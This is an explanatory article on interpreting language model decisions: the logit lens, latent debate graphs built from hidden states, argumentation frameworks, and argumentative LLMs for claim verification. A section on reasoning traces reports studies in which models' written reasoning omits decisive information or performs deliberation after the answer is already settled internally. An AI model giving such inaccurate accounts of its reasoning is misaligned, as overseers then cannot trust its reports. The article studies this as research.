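# Training-free symbolic explanations of language model decisions: what they show and where they fall short

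## What makes a language model a black box, and what an explanation must do

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. A chatbot produces its reply by running such a program repeatedly, adding one word or fragment each time. A user can also have the model judge a claim by asking for "True" or "False" and checking which word the model gives the higher probability. A training-free symbolic explanation tries to account for such a judgement by turning the numbers the model computed on the way to its answer into symbols, such as arguments for and against the claim, without training another model.

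People want such explanations largely because language models make errors. The models produce convincing but false statements, called hallucinations, and a false answer usually looks just like a true one. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, adds that people do not understand how a model's inner workings lead to its predictions. It calls the models "black boxes" and says that hallucinations and this lack of understanding both hinder their use where safety is at stake.

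Companies keep the insides of many commercial language models secret, but a model can be a black box even when its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are public. Meta has published all of the roughly 8 billion weights in Llama 3.1 8B, and anyone can download and read them, but nobody chose those numbers for a reason they could write down. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a model learns but leave open what it learns. In ordinary software, a programmer can find the line that tests whether a city lies in a country and read its variable names and perhaps a comment, but the file of weights has no such line or labels.

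A reader cannot label a model's internal numbers one at a time, because the meaning of each number depends on the others. Single units often respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be perpendicular, but three concepts can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Neither coordinate then corresponds to a single concept. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, since polysemanticity can also arise when a model has enough dimensions for its concepts.

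### One claim on its way to an answer

In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B the claim "The city of Zhangzhou is in China". They ended the prompt with "The statement is True or False:", so the model's next word was its verdict. It correctly predicted True. Every step of the calculation behind that prediction is open to inspection.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Uncommon names tend to need several tokens. The 70B version of Llama 3.1 uses four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a study of interpretability tools for non-experts. "Zhangzhou" probably takes more than one as well. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers. In the 8B version, each list has 4,096 numbers, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

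These lists pass through a stack of 32 layers. A layer is a block of computation that takes in the list for each token and adds something to it, and the list that a token has at a given layer is its hidden state. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions in the text, so that the state at "China" can come to depend on "Zhangzhou" some words earlier. The second comes from a multilayer perceptron, a small network that transforms each position separately and often does the work of retrieving facts. Leaving aside some rescaling, the hidden state h at layer l is

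`h_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1)) + MLP_l(h'_l)`

where h'_l is the state after attention has made its addition. Because every layer adds to what is already there, the last hidden state equals the starting list plus everything that all 32 layers contributed. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Attention lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. The hidden state at "city" therefore cannot contain a verdict on the claim, because "Zhangzhou" and "China" come later. Only the hidden states from "China" onwards can draw on the whole claim, which limits where it makes sense to look for reasons.

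The last component is the unembedding matrix, W_U, a table with one row of 4,096 numbers for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each row by the final hidden state, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score, or logit, for each token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If True scored 14 and False scored 12 (invented figures), and these were the only two tokens considered, softmax would give True a probability of 1/(1 + e^-2) ≈ 0.88. The model computes logits at every position in the prompt, but the verdict on Zhangzhou is the prediction that follows the final colon.

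When only True and False are permitted, the model's answer depends on the sign of one number, the dot product of the final hidden state with the difference between the output matrix's rows for True and False. If the False row is subtracted from the True row, a positive product means True and a negative one means False. It is harder to tell how the final state came to give a positive or negative product. With 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a prompt of 20 tokens produces about 2.6 million numbers, and the individual positions in a hidden state have no fixed meaning. Barez and colleagues note that one could rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and preserve the computation that matters.

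### The logit lens

There is one place where a hidden state does translate into words, and that is the last step. The logit lens, a technique that dates from 2020, applies the same step early. It takes the hidden state at some layer l, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, and shows which words the state already favours:

`logits_l = W_U h_l`

In practice, the model's final normalisation first rescales the state to a standard size. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows what the logit lens leaves out. The model's true output is W_U applied to the sum of the state at layer l and everything the later layers add. The logit lens sets those additions to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if the computation stopped at layer l.

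For the claim about Zhangzhou, one can apply the formula at layer 16 to the state at the final colon and compare the scores for True and False. The higher score shows whether the state leans towards the claim or against it. Doing this at each layer and position turns lists of numbers into a grid of True or False readings. The highest-scoring words can be informative even when they are not the answer. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a prompt about the Eiffel Tower that ends in Paris, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower".

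The lens assumes that earlier hidden states are in the format that the last layer takes as input. A language model's design does not guarantee this, and critics of the method have found models for which it often fails. Even when the words make sense, the lens shows only what someone can decode from a state. Later layers may never use that information, and the top-ranked word at layer 10 can be gone from the top ranks by layer 32.

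### Four ways to judge an explanation

We could want at least four different things from an explanation of why the model called the Zhangzhou claim true, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

Fidelity is the easiest to measure. For explanations that produce their own verdict, it is the share of cases in which that verdict matches the model's. A simplified copy that agrees with Llama on 450 of 500 claims has a fidelity of 90 percent. Fidelity doesn't depend on whether the claims are true. Llama answered True to the claim that J is the most commonly used letter in English writing, so a copy with perfect fidelity has to repeat that mistake. Chen and colleagues measure fidelity with what they call a consistency score. They describe a surrogate that scores well on it as "faithful", which can confuse readers because most of the field uses that word for a more demanding property.

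Faithfulness, in the stricter sense, is how accurately an explanation describes the process that produced the answer. The rule "the model outputs True whenever a claim pairs a Chinese-sounding name with China" could match the model's answers on hundreds of claims about cities. But if the model actually retrieves a stored fact about each city, the rule misdescribes how it reached every one of those answers. Counting matches will not reveal the error if the name's sound and the city's location point to the same answer in every test claim. Testing a claim where they point to different answers might reveal it, as might changing the model's internal states directly and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies.

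An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing. "Zhangzhou is a city in Fujian province, so the claim is true" would convince almost anyone. It would be just as convincing if the model answered True to every claim, because it is evidence about Chinese geography rather than about the model. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show that their methods' outputs are understandable but pay less attention to whether those outputs match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

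The fourth standard is whether a person who has seen the explanation can predict what the model will do next. Barez and colleagues define this as how much the explanation raises the probability that people correctly predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. For example, volunteers could read an explanation of the Zhangzhou answer and then predict how the model will respond to "The city of Zhangzhou is not in China". If 75 percent are right with the explanation and 60 percent without it, the improvement is 15 percentage points. An explanation that people like but that doesn't improve their predictions has given them little more than a feeling of understanding.

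An explanation can meet some of these standards and fail the others. A complete printout of Llama's weights, with every multiplication it performed on the Zhangzhou prompt, would have perfect fidelity. It would also be perfectly faithful, because it is the process itself. But readers would not find it convincing or illuminating, and they could not use it to predict the next answer without a computer to redo the arithmetic. The model would still be a black box to them. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out almost all of this detail and still be right about what it keeps, and fidelity alone cannot show whether the right details were kept.

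### Surrogates, and systems that need none

One way to avoid this difficulty is not to use an opaque model. Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish models that people can understand directly, such as small decision trees, from models so complex that they need a separate method to explain them afterwards. A decision tree that judges claims about cities might look up the city in a gazetteer, compare the country listed there with the country in the claim, and answer according to whether they match. The path through the tree is both how it reaches the answer and the explanation for it, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the decision.

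Designing a model to be interpretable usually reduces its performance. Concept bottleneck models, which force a neural network to pass its information through concepts that people have named in advance, lose accuracy when those concepts leave out something relevant. Barez and colleagues describe newer versions that recover the accuracy by letting extra information through, but that information is not interpretable.

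Anyone who wants to understand an existing language model has to explain it after it has been built. A common tool for this is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original and that people can inspect. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, a conventional surrogate S imitates only the answers of the model M, so that S(x) ≈ M(x) for an input x. A structured surrogate is meant to approximate both the model's answer and its internal organisation. Matching answers are easy to count, but there is no equally obvious way to measure how well the internal organisation matches. A surrogate's decision is transparent in the same way as the decision tree's, but it explains the language model only to the extent that the surrogate and the language model work alike.

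Some surrogates and readers learn from examples; others are training-free, meaning that they fit no parameters of their own to data. The logit lens is training-free because it uses only the unembedding matrix, which is already part of the model. The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues adds a trained correction for each layer, which for a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers means fitting nearly 17 million values per layer. Training-free methods need little compute, and they avoid the risk that a sufficiently flexible trained reader may work out the answer itself, which is then wrongly attributed to the model. However, a training-free method can still use components that somebody else trained, and its designers must choose which hidden states to read and how to combine them, without any fitting to data that could correct poor choices.

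Researchers have taken three approaches to explaining a verdict like the one on Zhangzhou. Chen, Yin and Toni build a symbolic surrogate directly from the model's internal states. Their method, latent debate, treats each state as an argument for or against the claim and computes a verdict from the whole set. A second group puts the explanation into words, either by having the model write out its reasoning or by building systems that decide through explicit arguments. A third group holds that internal states can't be read properly without a trained decoder, or that only interventions such as activation patching, which swaps a state from one run into another, can show which states the answer depends on.

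## Latent debate: reading internal states as arguments for and against

People sometimes make several language models debate to get better answers. Each model writes an answer, reads the others' answers and revises its own, until they agree or a judge picks a winner. Disagreement is a useful warning sign even with one model, because hallucinated answers tend to vary when someone repeats the question. Chen and colleagues use a method called latent debate to look for similar disagreement inside a single model while it processes a question once.

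In latent debate, Chen and colleagues use "argument" as a metaphor for any internal signal that can be read as favouring or opposing a claim. Their general framework consists of these signals, an interpreter that gives each signal a direction and a strength, and a "thinking module" that combines them into a verdict. Each part can be implemented in different ways. For example, the signals could be attention patterns, and the thinking module could be another neural network. In the version they built and tested, the signals are hidden states, the interpreter is the logit lens, and a graph with fixed arithmetic produces the verdict.

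### Where the graph comes from

The graph comes from computational argumentation, a branch of AI. In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. Suppose Ann says the museum is open, Ben replies that it closes on Mondays, and Carla points out that today is Tuesday. Carla's argument attacks Ben's, and Ben's attacks Ann's. Nothing attacks Carla's argument, so we accept it, reject Ben's and accept Ann's. We could reach the same result from three unlabelled dots and two arrows, because Dung's approach considers only how arguments relate to each other. This is why even a list of 4,096 numbers can be treated as an argument.

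Dung's graphs can't express that one argument is stronger than another. Quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks, or QBAFs, add numerical strengths and let arguments support each other as well as attack. A QBAF has four parts, which researchers write together as

`Q = ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩`

The arguments themselves make up A, and there can be only finitely many of them. R⁻ lists the attacks, R⁺ lists the supports, and τ gives each argument an initial strength, usually between 0 and 1. The initial strength is how much weight an argument deserves before anyone considers the others.

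A gradual semantics is a rule that turns these initial strengths into final ones. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) describes a common type of rule with two steps. An aggregation function combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and an influence function uses that number to adjust the argument's initial strength.

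*Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an animal that has stripes and eats plants must be classified as a zebra, a horse or a tiger. The two features and three animals are the arguments, and each starts with a strength of 0.5. Both features support "zebra", while "horse" and "tiger" each have one supporter and one attacker. The DF-QuAD rule subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results, does the same for the supporters, and then subtracts the second product from the first. "Zebra" has no attackers, so its first product is 1 by convention, and the difference is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The influence function then moves "zebra" 75 percent of the way from 0.5 to 1, which gives 0.875. For "horse" and "tiger" the two products are equal, so both stay at 0.5.

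Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, showed that a multilayer perceptron with a standard activation function is already a QBAF. Each neuron is an argument, each connection with a positive weight is a support, and each connection with a negative weight is an attack. For example, a neuron with a bias of 0 might receive one connection of weight 2 from a neuron with activation 0.9 and another of weight −1 from a neuron with activation 0.4. The weighted sum is 1.4, and the logistic function turns it into an activation of 0.80. In argumentation terms, an argument with initial strength 0.5 has one supporter and one attacker, and its final strength is 0.80. The calculation is the same in both descriptions, so the translation is exact.

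Potyka also found that the resulting semantics fully satisfies nearly all of 14 properties that researchers consider desirable. But he wrote that neural networks "remain difficult to understand due to their size and density". A graph with thousands of arguments, each attacking or supporting thousands of others, is no easier to follow than the original network.

Other researchers looked for argumentative explanations that people could follow. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) explains single predictions in a way that reflects a network's layers as well as its inputs and output. Participants in its experiments found these explanations comprehensible. SpArX (Ayoobi, Potyka and Toni, 2023) groups similar neurons in a multilayer perceptron, merges each group into one neuron, and reads the smaller network as a QBAF. *ILLC* (2025) modifies SpArX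 by compressing the network one layer at a time, aiming to keep its structure closer to the original's. Toni co-authored *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, SpArX and latent debate.

Like Potyka's translation, latent debate aims to mirror a network's internal structure. Potyka uses the network's weights to determine which arguments are connected and how strongly. That method does not carry over directly to a language model, because attention makes the connections between positions depend on the text. Chen and colleagues instead chose a simple pattern of connections themselves and took the arguments' initial strengths from the model.

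### From a prompt to a graph

Chen and colleagues first select hidden states from the last few tokens of the prompt, which they call thinking steps. These are the final token of the claim and the tokens of the instruction after it, "The statement is True or False:". The hidden states at these tokens are the ones that can draw on the whole claim. The method uses every layer except the last, which directly produces the output and is left out for that reason. Llama 3.1 8B has 31 such layers, so a graph over six tokens would have 31 × 6 = 186 latent arguments.

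The next step is to find out which way each state leans. The logit lens gives a score for True and a score for False, and softmax turns the pair into probabilities:

`interpret(h) = softmax(W_U[True, False] h)`

The method then rescales the result to run from −1 to 1. The simplest way is to take 2p − 1, where p is the probability of True. If a state gives True a score of 14 and False a score of 12, p is 0.88 and the initial strength is 0.76. With the scores reversed it would be −0.76, and with equal scores it would be 0.

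The negative half of the scale matters because ordinary QBAFs cannot represent a reason for False as a negative number. Suppose two connected states give True probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Both lean towards False, so we would expect the first to push the second further towards False. But a standard semantics treats 0.3 as modest support and raises the second state, in DF-QuAD's case from 0.2 to 0.44. On the new scale the states have strengths of −0.4 and −0.6, and Chen and colleagues' rule for it moves the second to about −0.75, which corresponds to a True probability of about 0.12.

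Not every token matters equally to the meaning of a text, so the method gives each one a weight. It deletes the token, asks a separate model how similar the shortened text is to the original, and subtracts the similarity from 1:

`weight(t) = 1 − similarity(text, text without t)`

The separate model is a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and scores how close they are in meaning. In an example from Chen and colleagues, deleting "not" from "Tokyo is not in Japan" reverses the meaning, so "not" gets a high weight, while "is" gets a low one because deleting it changes little. The weight is one minus the similarity score, so scores of 0.4 and 0.97 would give weights of 0.6 and 0.03. Each token's weight multiplies the initial strength of every latent argument at that token, in every layer.

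The Tokyo example explains the formula well but is slightly misleading about what the weights do in practice. The graph begins at the last token of the claim, which here would be "Japan", so it excludes the hidden states at "not". The weights that affect the verdict belong mainly to the words of the instruction, which are the same for every claim. If the cross-encoder scores the final colon as contributing almost nothing to the meaning, the states at the colon will have almost no initial strength, and their final strengths will depend on the arguments that feed into them.

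Within each layer, every token's argument points to the argument of the next token on its right, so the rightmost argument collects the results for the layer. The rightmost arguments then form a chain from the lowest layer to the highest, ending in the top right corner. The surrogate answers True if the final strength of this last argument is positive or zero, and False if it is negative. Every other argument has one outgoing arrow, so a graph of 186 arguments has 185 arrows. Chen and colleagues kept the graph this sparse so that people could follow it. A version with many more connections agreed with the models less often on average.

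An arrow is a support if the two arguments it joins have the same sign and an attack if their signs differ. This gives "attack" two meanings, since a latent argument with negative strength attacks the claim but supports another negative latent argument. If every hidden state leaned towards False, every argument would attack the claim, but the graph would have no attack arrows.

### The update rule

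The calculation begins with the arguments that have no incoming arrows and follows the arrows from there. For each argument it first adds up the final strengths of everything that points to it, with their signs, and calls the total E, for energy. Then it combines E with the argument's initial strength τ and token weight w:

`σ = tanh(E) + wτ(1 − tanh|E|)`

Here σ is the final strength. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1 and leaves small numbers almost unchanged. If nothing points to an argument, E is 0 and the formula reduces to wτ. Chen and colleagues say such an argument keeps its initial strength, which agrees with the formula if the initial strength includes the weight.

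The rule is easier to understand with w set to 1 and the two signs of E written separately:

`σ = τ + (1 − τ) tanh(E)` if E is positive or zero

`σ = τ − (1 + τ) tanh|E|` if E is negative

The distance from τ to the top of the scale is 1 − τ, and the distance to the bottom is 1 + τ. So incoming arguments for True move an argument's strength some fraction of the way to 1, and incoming arguments for False move it some fraction of the way to −1. The size of E determines the fraction. DF-QuAD adjusts strengths the same way on its own scale, but it aggregates by multiplication. Potyka points out that, as a result, an argument with an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1 keeps its initial strength, whatever other attackers and supporters it has. With addition, those two cancel and the others still affect the final strength.

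Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with a decision about playing football. The proposal, "We should go play football this afternoon", has an initial strength of 0.5. "We'd better not because it may rain" starts at −0.5 and attacks the proposal because their signs differ. A forecast of no rain starts at 0.1 and attacks the worry about rain. "Playing football will be fun and refreshing" starts at 0.6 and supports the proposal. The example has no tokens, so w is 1 throughout.

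Nothing points to the forecast or the argument about fun, so they stay at 0.1 and 0.6. For the rain argument, E is 0.1 and tanh(0.1) is about 0.10. The distance from −0.5 to 1 is 1.5, so the argument moves up by about 0.15. It ends at −0.35, weakened by the forecast but not overturned. The proposal to play football receives −0.35 from the rain argument and 0.6 from the argument about fun, so its E is 0.25. It moves 24 percent of the way from 0.5 to 1 and ends at 0.62, slightly stronger than it started despite the objection.

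The labels "attack" and "support" don't affect this calculation, since E is a sum of signed numbers. They describe whether two arguments agree, and they can change during the calculation. A forecast strength above about 0.35 would push the rain argument's strength past zero. The arrow from the rain argument to the proposal would then change from an attack to a support, and "it may rain" would count in favour of playing football. This is odd for arguments in English, but less so for hidden states, whose strengths only measure how far they lean towards True or False.

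### A grid small enough to check by hand

A real graph has around 30 layers, but two layers and two tokens are enough to show how the connections work. Suppose the lower layer has initial strengths of −0.4 and −0.2, from left to right, and the upper layer has 0.3 and 0.5. All token weights are 1. The model's early states therefore lean towards False and its later ones towards True.

| Latent argument | Initial strength τ | Incoming total E | Final strength σ |
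|---|---|---|---|
| Lower left | −0.4 | none | −0.40 |
| Lower right | −0.2 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| Upper left | 0.3 | none | 0.30 |
| Upper right | 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

The lower right argument receives −0.4 from its neighbour. Since tanh(0.4) is 0.38, it moves 38 percent of the way from −0.2 to −1 and ends at about −0.50. Both arguments are negative, so the arrow between them is a support, and the layer's final value is more strongly False than either state was alone. The upper right argument then receives 0.3 from its left and −0.50 from below. The sum, about −0.20, lowers it from 0.5 to 0.20. It is still positive, so the surrogate predicts True. The graph has one attack arrow, from the lower right to the upper right.

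A majority vote over these four states would be a tie. The graph breaks the tie because the upper right argument comes last and starts with a fairly high strength. If it had started below about 0.25, the same incoming total of −0.20 would have made it negative. That total lowers its strength by 0.30, but a total of +0.20 would have raised it by only 0.10, because its starting strength of 0.5 is three times as far from the minimum as from the maximum.

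Token weights can reverse the surrogate's answer. Suppose the left token keeps its weight of 1 but the right token is something like a colon, with a weight of 0.1. The lower right argument now ends at about −0.39, since its own initial strength adds very little. The upper right argument's effective initial strength drops from 0.5 to 0.05, so an incoming total of about −0.09 brings it to −0.05. The surrogate now answers False because a separate similarity model gave the right token a lower weight, even though the language model's four hidden states are unchanged.

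### Two decision paths

Chen and colleagues draw the results for Llama 3.1 8B as coloured grids, with one cell for each latent argument. A cell is blue if its argument supports the claim and red if it attacks it. They print two of these grids side by side, one for the Zhangzhou claim and one for the false claim that J is the most commonly used letter in English writing.

Llama answered True in both cases, so its replies alone don't distinguish them. The drawings are meant to show a difference in how the model reached those answers. Chen and colleagues present the grid for the letter J as having more disagreement among its cells, and they write in the caption that more controversy leads to hallucination. Two hand-picked claims can't establish that, but the drawings do show what the method offers beyond a bare answer. Chen and colleagues later used the number of attack arrows as one of the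 features in their hallucination detector.

The colours in such a drawing show the logit lens reading for each state, and the lens can be unreliable in early layers. A column that is red in the lower layers and blue above therefore shows that the readings changed, which does not necessarily mean that the model's judgement changed.

### Transparent, training-free and property-satisfying

Chen and colleagues claim three benefits for their method, and the drawings are meant to illustrate one of them, transparency. There is a strong case that the surrogate, at least, is transparent. Each latent argument has a position in the model, a sign and a strength, and a one-line formula determines each final strength. This gives a complete explanation, which anyone can check, of why the top right argument came out at 0.20.

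Yin and colleagues define a removal-based measure for QBAFs that can show which arguments the verdict depended on. An argument's contribution is the final strength of the argument of interest with that argument present, minus its recalculated strength with that argument deleted. In the two-by-two grid, deleting the lower right argument would raise the top right one from 0.20 to about 0.65, so the lower right argument's contribution was −0.45. The upper left argument's contribution was 0.40, since deleting it would lower the top right one to about −0.20 and turn the surrogate's answer to False.

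The joint contribution of several arguments need not equal the sum of their individual contributions. Deleting the lower left argument alone raises the top right one to 0.55, a contribution of −0.35. But the lower left argument acts only through the lower right one, so deleting both has the same effect as deleting the lower right one alone. Their joint contribution is therefore −0.45, not −0.80. In a QBAF with a different semantics, Naudot and colleagues found two arguments that each lowered the final strength of a third when considered separately but raised it when considered together. To find what a group of hidden states contributed, a reader should therefore delete the whole group and recalculate, which takes almost no time on a graph of this size.

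The method is training-free because the unembedding matrix comes with the language model, Chen and colleagues use an existing cross-encoder unchanged, and the rest is fixed arithmetic. It is easy to apply to a new language model with public weights because it doesn't require collecting labelled claims. The surrogate agreed with Llama 2 13B on about 97 percent of claims, averaged over seven datasets.

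The method also takes little compute. Comparing True and False for 186 hidden states with 4,096 numbers each takes about 1.5 million multiplications, while Llama 3.1 8B needs roughly 8 billion to process a single token. Most of the method's compute probably goes to the token weights, since the cross-encoder has to compare two texts for each token in the graph.

The remaining benefit is that the graph has what Chen and colleagues call desirable theoretical properties. They prove one of these, monotonicity, which means that an argument's final strength σ never goes down if its incoming total E goes up and everything else stays the same. They argue that this makes the framework behave as people would expect when someone adds an argument or changes an initial strength.

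The proof consists of taking the derivative of σ with respect to E, with w set to 1. For positive and negative E it is

`(1 − tanh²(E))(1 − τ)` and `(1 − tanh²(E))(1 + τ)`

The first factor is always positive because tanh stays strictly between −1 and 1. The other factors, 1 − τ and 1 + τ, cannot be negative because τ lies between −1 and 1. So the slope is never negative, and there is no jump between the two pieces of the formula because they meet at E = 0. The same reasoning works for any token weight between 0 and 1, because wτ stays within the same limits as τ.

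Monotonicity extends from single arguments to the whole graph. In an argument's final strength, its initial strength has the coefficient w(1 − tanh|E|), which is never negative. Raising an argument's initial strength therefore never lowers its own final strength or that of any argument further along the arrows. If the surrogate's answer is True, moving one of the 186 hidden states closer to True cannot change the answer to False.

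This is an advantage over training a neural network to predict the verdict from the same 186 readings. Such a network might well learn to treat a strong lean towards True at layer 12 as a reason to answer False, and anyone reading the coloured grid would then misread it. In latent debate a blue cell can never count against the claim, but this guarantee applies only to the surrogate's arithmetic, not to how Llama uses the state.

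## The case for explanations in words: written reasoning and decisions made by argument

A grid of red and blue cells is little help in disputing Llama's verdict that J is the most common letter in English writing, because it contains no reason that a person could look up or reject. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), in *The Argument is the Explanation*, argue that AI systems should give people the kind of reasons they already expect from one another. "Humans are black boxes", they write, and society functions by judging people's arguments without observing their neurons. On this view, someone who relies on an AI system needs a chain of reasoning they can verify and doesn't need a picture of the mechanism.

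### Reasoning the model writes for itself

The simplest way to get reasons in words is to ask the model for them. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning step by step before it answers. This works without extra training, although developers now also train models to produce long reasoning. The written reasoning can contain any statement, such as that Zhangzhou is in Fujian province, whereas a latent argument can only count towards True or False.

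However, the model produces its reasoning like any other text, one token at a time, and nothing forces the answer to follow from it. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe earlier experiments in which models left decisive information out of their reasoning, or kept the same answer after an experimenter edited the reasoning. They examine when the model settles on its answer and whether the written reasoning reflects that moment.

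Li and colleagues ran nine open-weight models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks that include mathematics, logic, planning and science. A program split each piece of reasoning into steps. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens on the model's hidden states to read the probability of the correct answer. They counted a probability above 0.3 as commitment, and compared it with whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. If a model writes ten steps, commits internally at step 3 and states the answer at step 10, the two measures match only at steps 1, 2 and 10, so the agreement is 30 percent.

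On average, the readings agreed on 61.9 percent of steps. Agreement depended heavily on the benchmark. It was 91 percent for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic puzzles and 4 percent for Qwen2.5 32B on a planning task. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five overlapping types. In 58.0 percent of the mismatches, the internal reading had already settled and barely changed while the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

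An early commitment doesn't by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. A mathematician who sees the answer at once may still write out a proof that justifies it. The experiments in which Li and colleagues changed the text are more informative. Replacing the steps that followed an internal commitment changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. When they cut the reasoning short, accuracy was 7.8 points higher if they cut it at one of these late steps than if they cut it at random, though some gap is expected because a random cut may fall before the model has settled on an answer.

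Training a model to reason changed the mix of mismatches. Li and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 32B with a version that learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The share of mismatches in which the model kept writing after settling on an answer fell from 57.6 to 37.4 percent, but the share in which the internal reading and the text strongly disagreed rose from 7.1 to 28.9 percent. On the planning task, the trained version answered 98.3 percent of questions correctly, but agreement was only 33 percent. Across models and benchmarks, written reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where agreement was lowest, though this correlation depends heavily on the planning task.

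All of this evidence against written reasoning comes from the logit lens, which latent debate also uses. Anyone who cites it against written reasoning therefore has to accept that hidden states can be informative. Li and colleagues checked the lens against other methods. A tuned lens gave the same reading at least 99.2 percent of the time, and Patchscopes, which uses the model itself to decode a hidden state, agreed on about 75 percent of steps. In nearly all the disagreements, the logit lens had missed a commitment. Li and colleagues also removed the direction of the correct answer from the hidden states, which changed whether the answer was right in up to 55 percent of cases. That figure comes from one model on 20 problems, at the most effective of several settings.

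The study measures timing and does not establish whether the stated reasons are the real ones. It also tracks only the correct answer, so if a model settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, the two readings agree at every step. The nine models are much smaller than the leading commercial systems, whose figures could be higher or lower.

### Verdicts computed from arguments

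Argumentative LLMs address the loose connection between reasons and answer by calculating the final decision from the reasons instead of asking the language model for it. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, ask a model for one short argument that supports a claim and one that attacks it. They use a separate prompt to ask how likely each argument is to be valid, from 0 to 100 percent. The arguments and scores form a QBAF like the ones behind latent debate, except that each argument is an English sentence. The DF-QuAD rule then computes the claim's final strength, and the verdict is True if this is above 0.5.

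With one argument on each side, DF-QuAD moves the claim's strength towards 1 if the supporting argument scores higher and towards 0 if the attacking argument does. The difference between the two scores sets the fraction of the remaining distance it moves. Suppose the claim that Zhangzhou is in China starts at a neutral 0.5. The model writes a supporting argument that Zhangzhou is a city in Fujian province, which it scores 0.7, and an attacking argument that many places outside China have Chinese names, which it scores 0.9. The attacking argument is stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 and the verdict is False. A user can object that the attacking argument is true but hardly shows that Zhangzhou is outside China, and lower its score to 0.5. The supporting argument is then stronger by 0.2, so the claim's strength becomes 0.6 and the verdict changes to True.

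Freedman and colleagues report a real case of the same edit. Mixtral, an open-weight model, had scored a fallacious attacking argument at 0.9, which led the system to reject a true claim. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

They call this property contestability and prove two guarantees for DF-QuAD. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the score of one on the other side never increases it. The same holds for adding an argument to either side. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as on the claim's side. These guarantees resemble the monotonicity of latent debate, but they apply to the system's actual decision.

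An edit can still have no effect, for example when a user changes one attacker's score while another attacker has a strength of 1. The guarantees also hold for a mistaken user, who can turn a correct verdict into a wrong one by the same steps.

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The claims in TruthfulClaim target common misconceptions, those in StrategyClaim require several facts to be combined, and those in MedClaim come from medical exams. Averaging the published results over the seven models gives these accuracies, in percent:

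| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| Direct answer | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Confidence in the claim, no arguments | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at the model's estimate | 74 | 66 | 58 |
| Two arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 55 |

With an estimated starting score, argumentative LLMs come close to chain-of-thought prompting in accuracy. Freedman and colleagues call the performance comparable and present being able to explain and contest decisions as the added benefit. With a starting score of 0.5, accuracy drops by 3 to 7 points. Adding arguments for and against each argument didn't help much on average.

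Most of the accuracy probably comes from the claim's estimated starting score, the only number in the graph with no argument behind it. In the row for confidence alone, the model gives the claim a single number without arguments, and does about as well as the version that adds two arguments to an estimated starting score. In an illustration about whether Spain once banned Kepler's works, the supporting argument scores 0.85, the attacking argument scores 0.70, and the claim ends at 0.75. By the DF-QuAD rule, the claim must have started at about 0.71, so the arguments moved it by only 0.04.

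A high or low starting score also makes a verdict harder to contest. If the Zhangzhou claim had started at 0.3, lowering the attacker to 0.5 would have raised the claim's strength only to 0.44, and the verdict would have stayed False. The user would have to lower the attacker below about 0.41 or change the starting score, which has no stated reason to argue against.

### Correcting an argument for every case

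A user's correction to an argumentative LLM affects only one claim. If the model makes the same bad argument about the next claim, the user has to correct it again. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) therefore has the model write general arguments in advance. In the paper's system, ArgEval, a language model uses a set of policy documents to list the available options and write arguments for and against each one. The model also scores each argument and attaches a condition that determines when it applies.

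They tried this on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines. One argument against surgery, for instance, applies only to patients aged 65 or over. For a new patient, the language model extracts facts such as age and tumour location from a description. A program removes the arguments whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD uses the rest to score each treatment.

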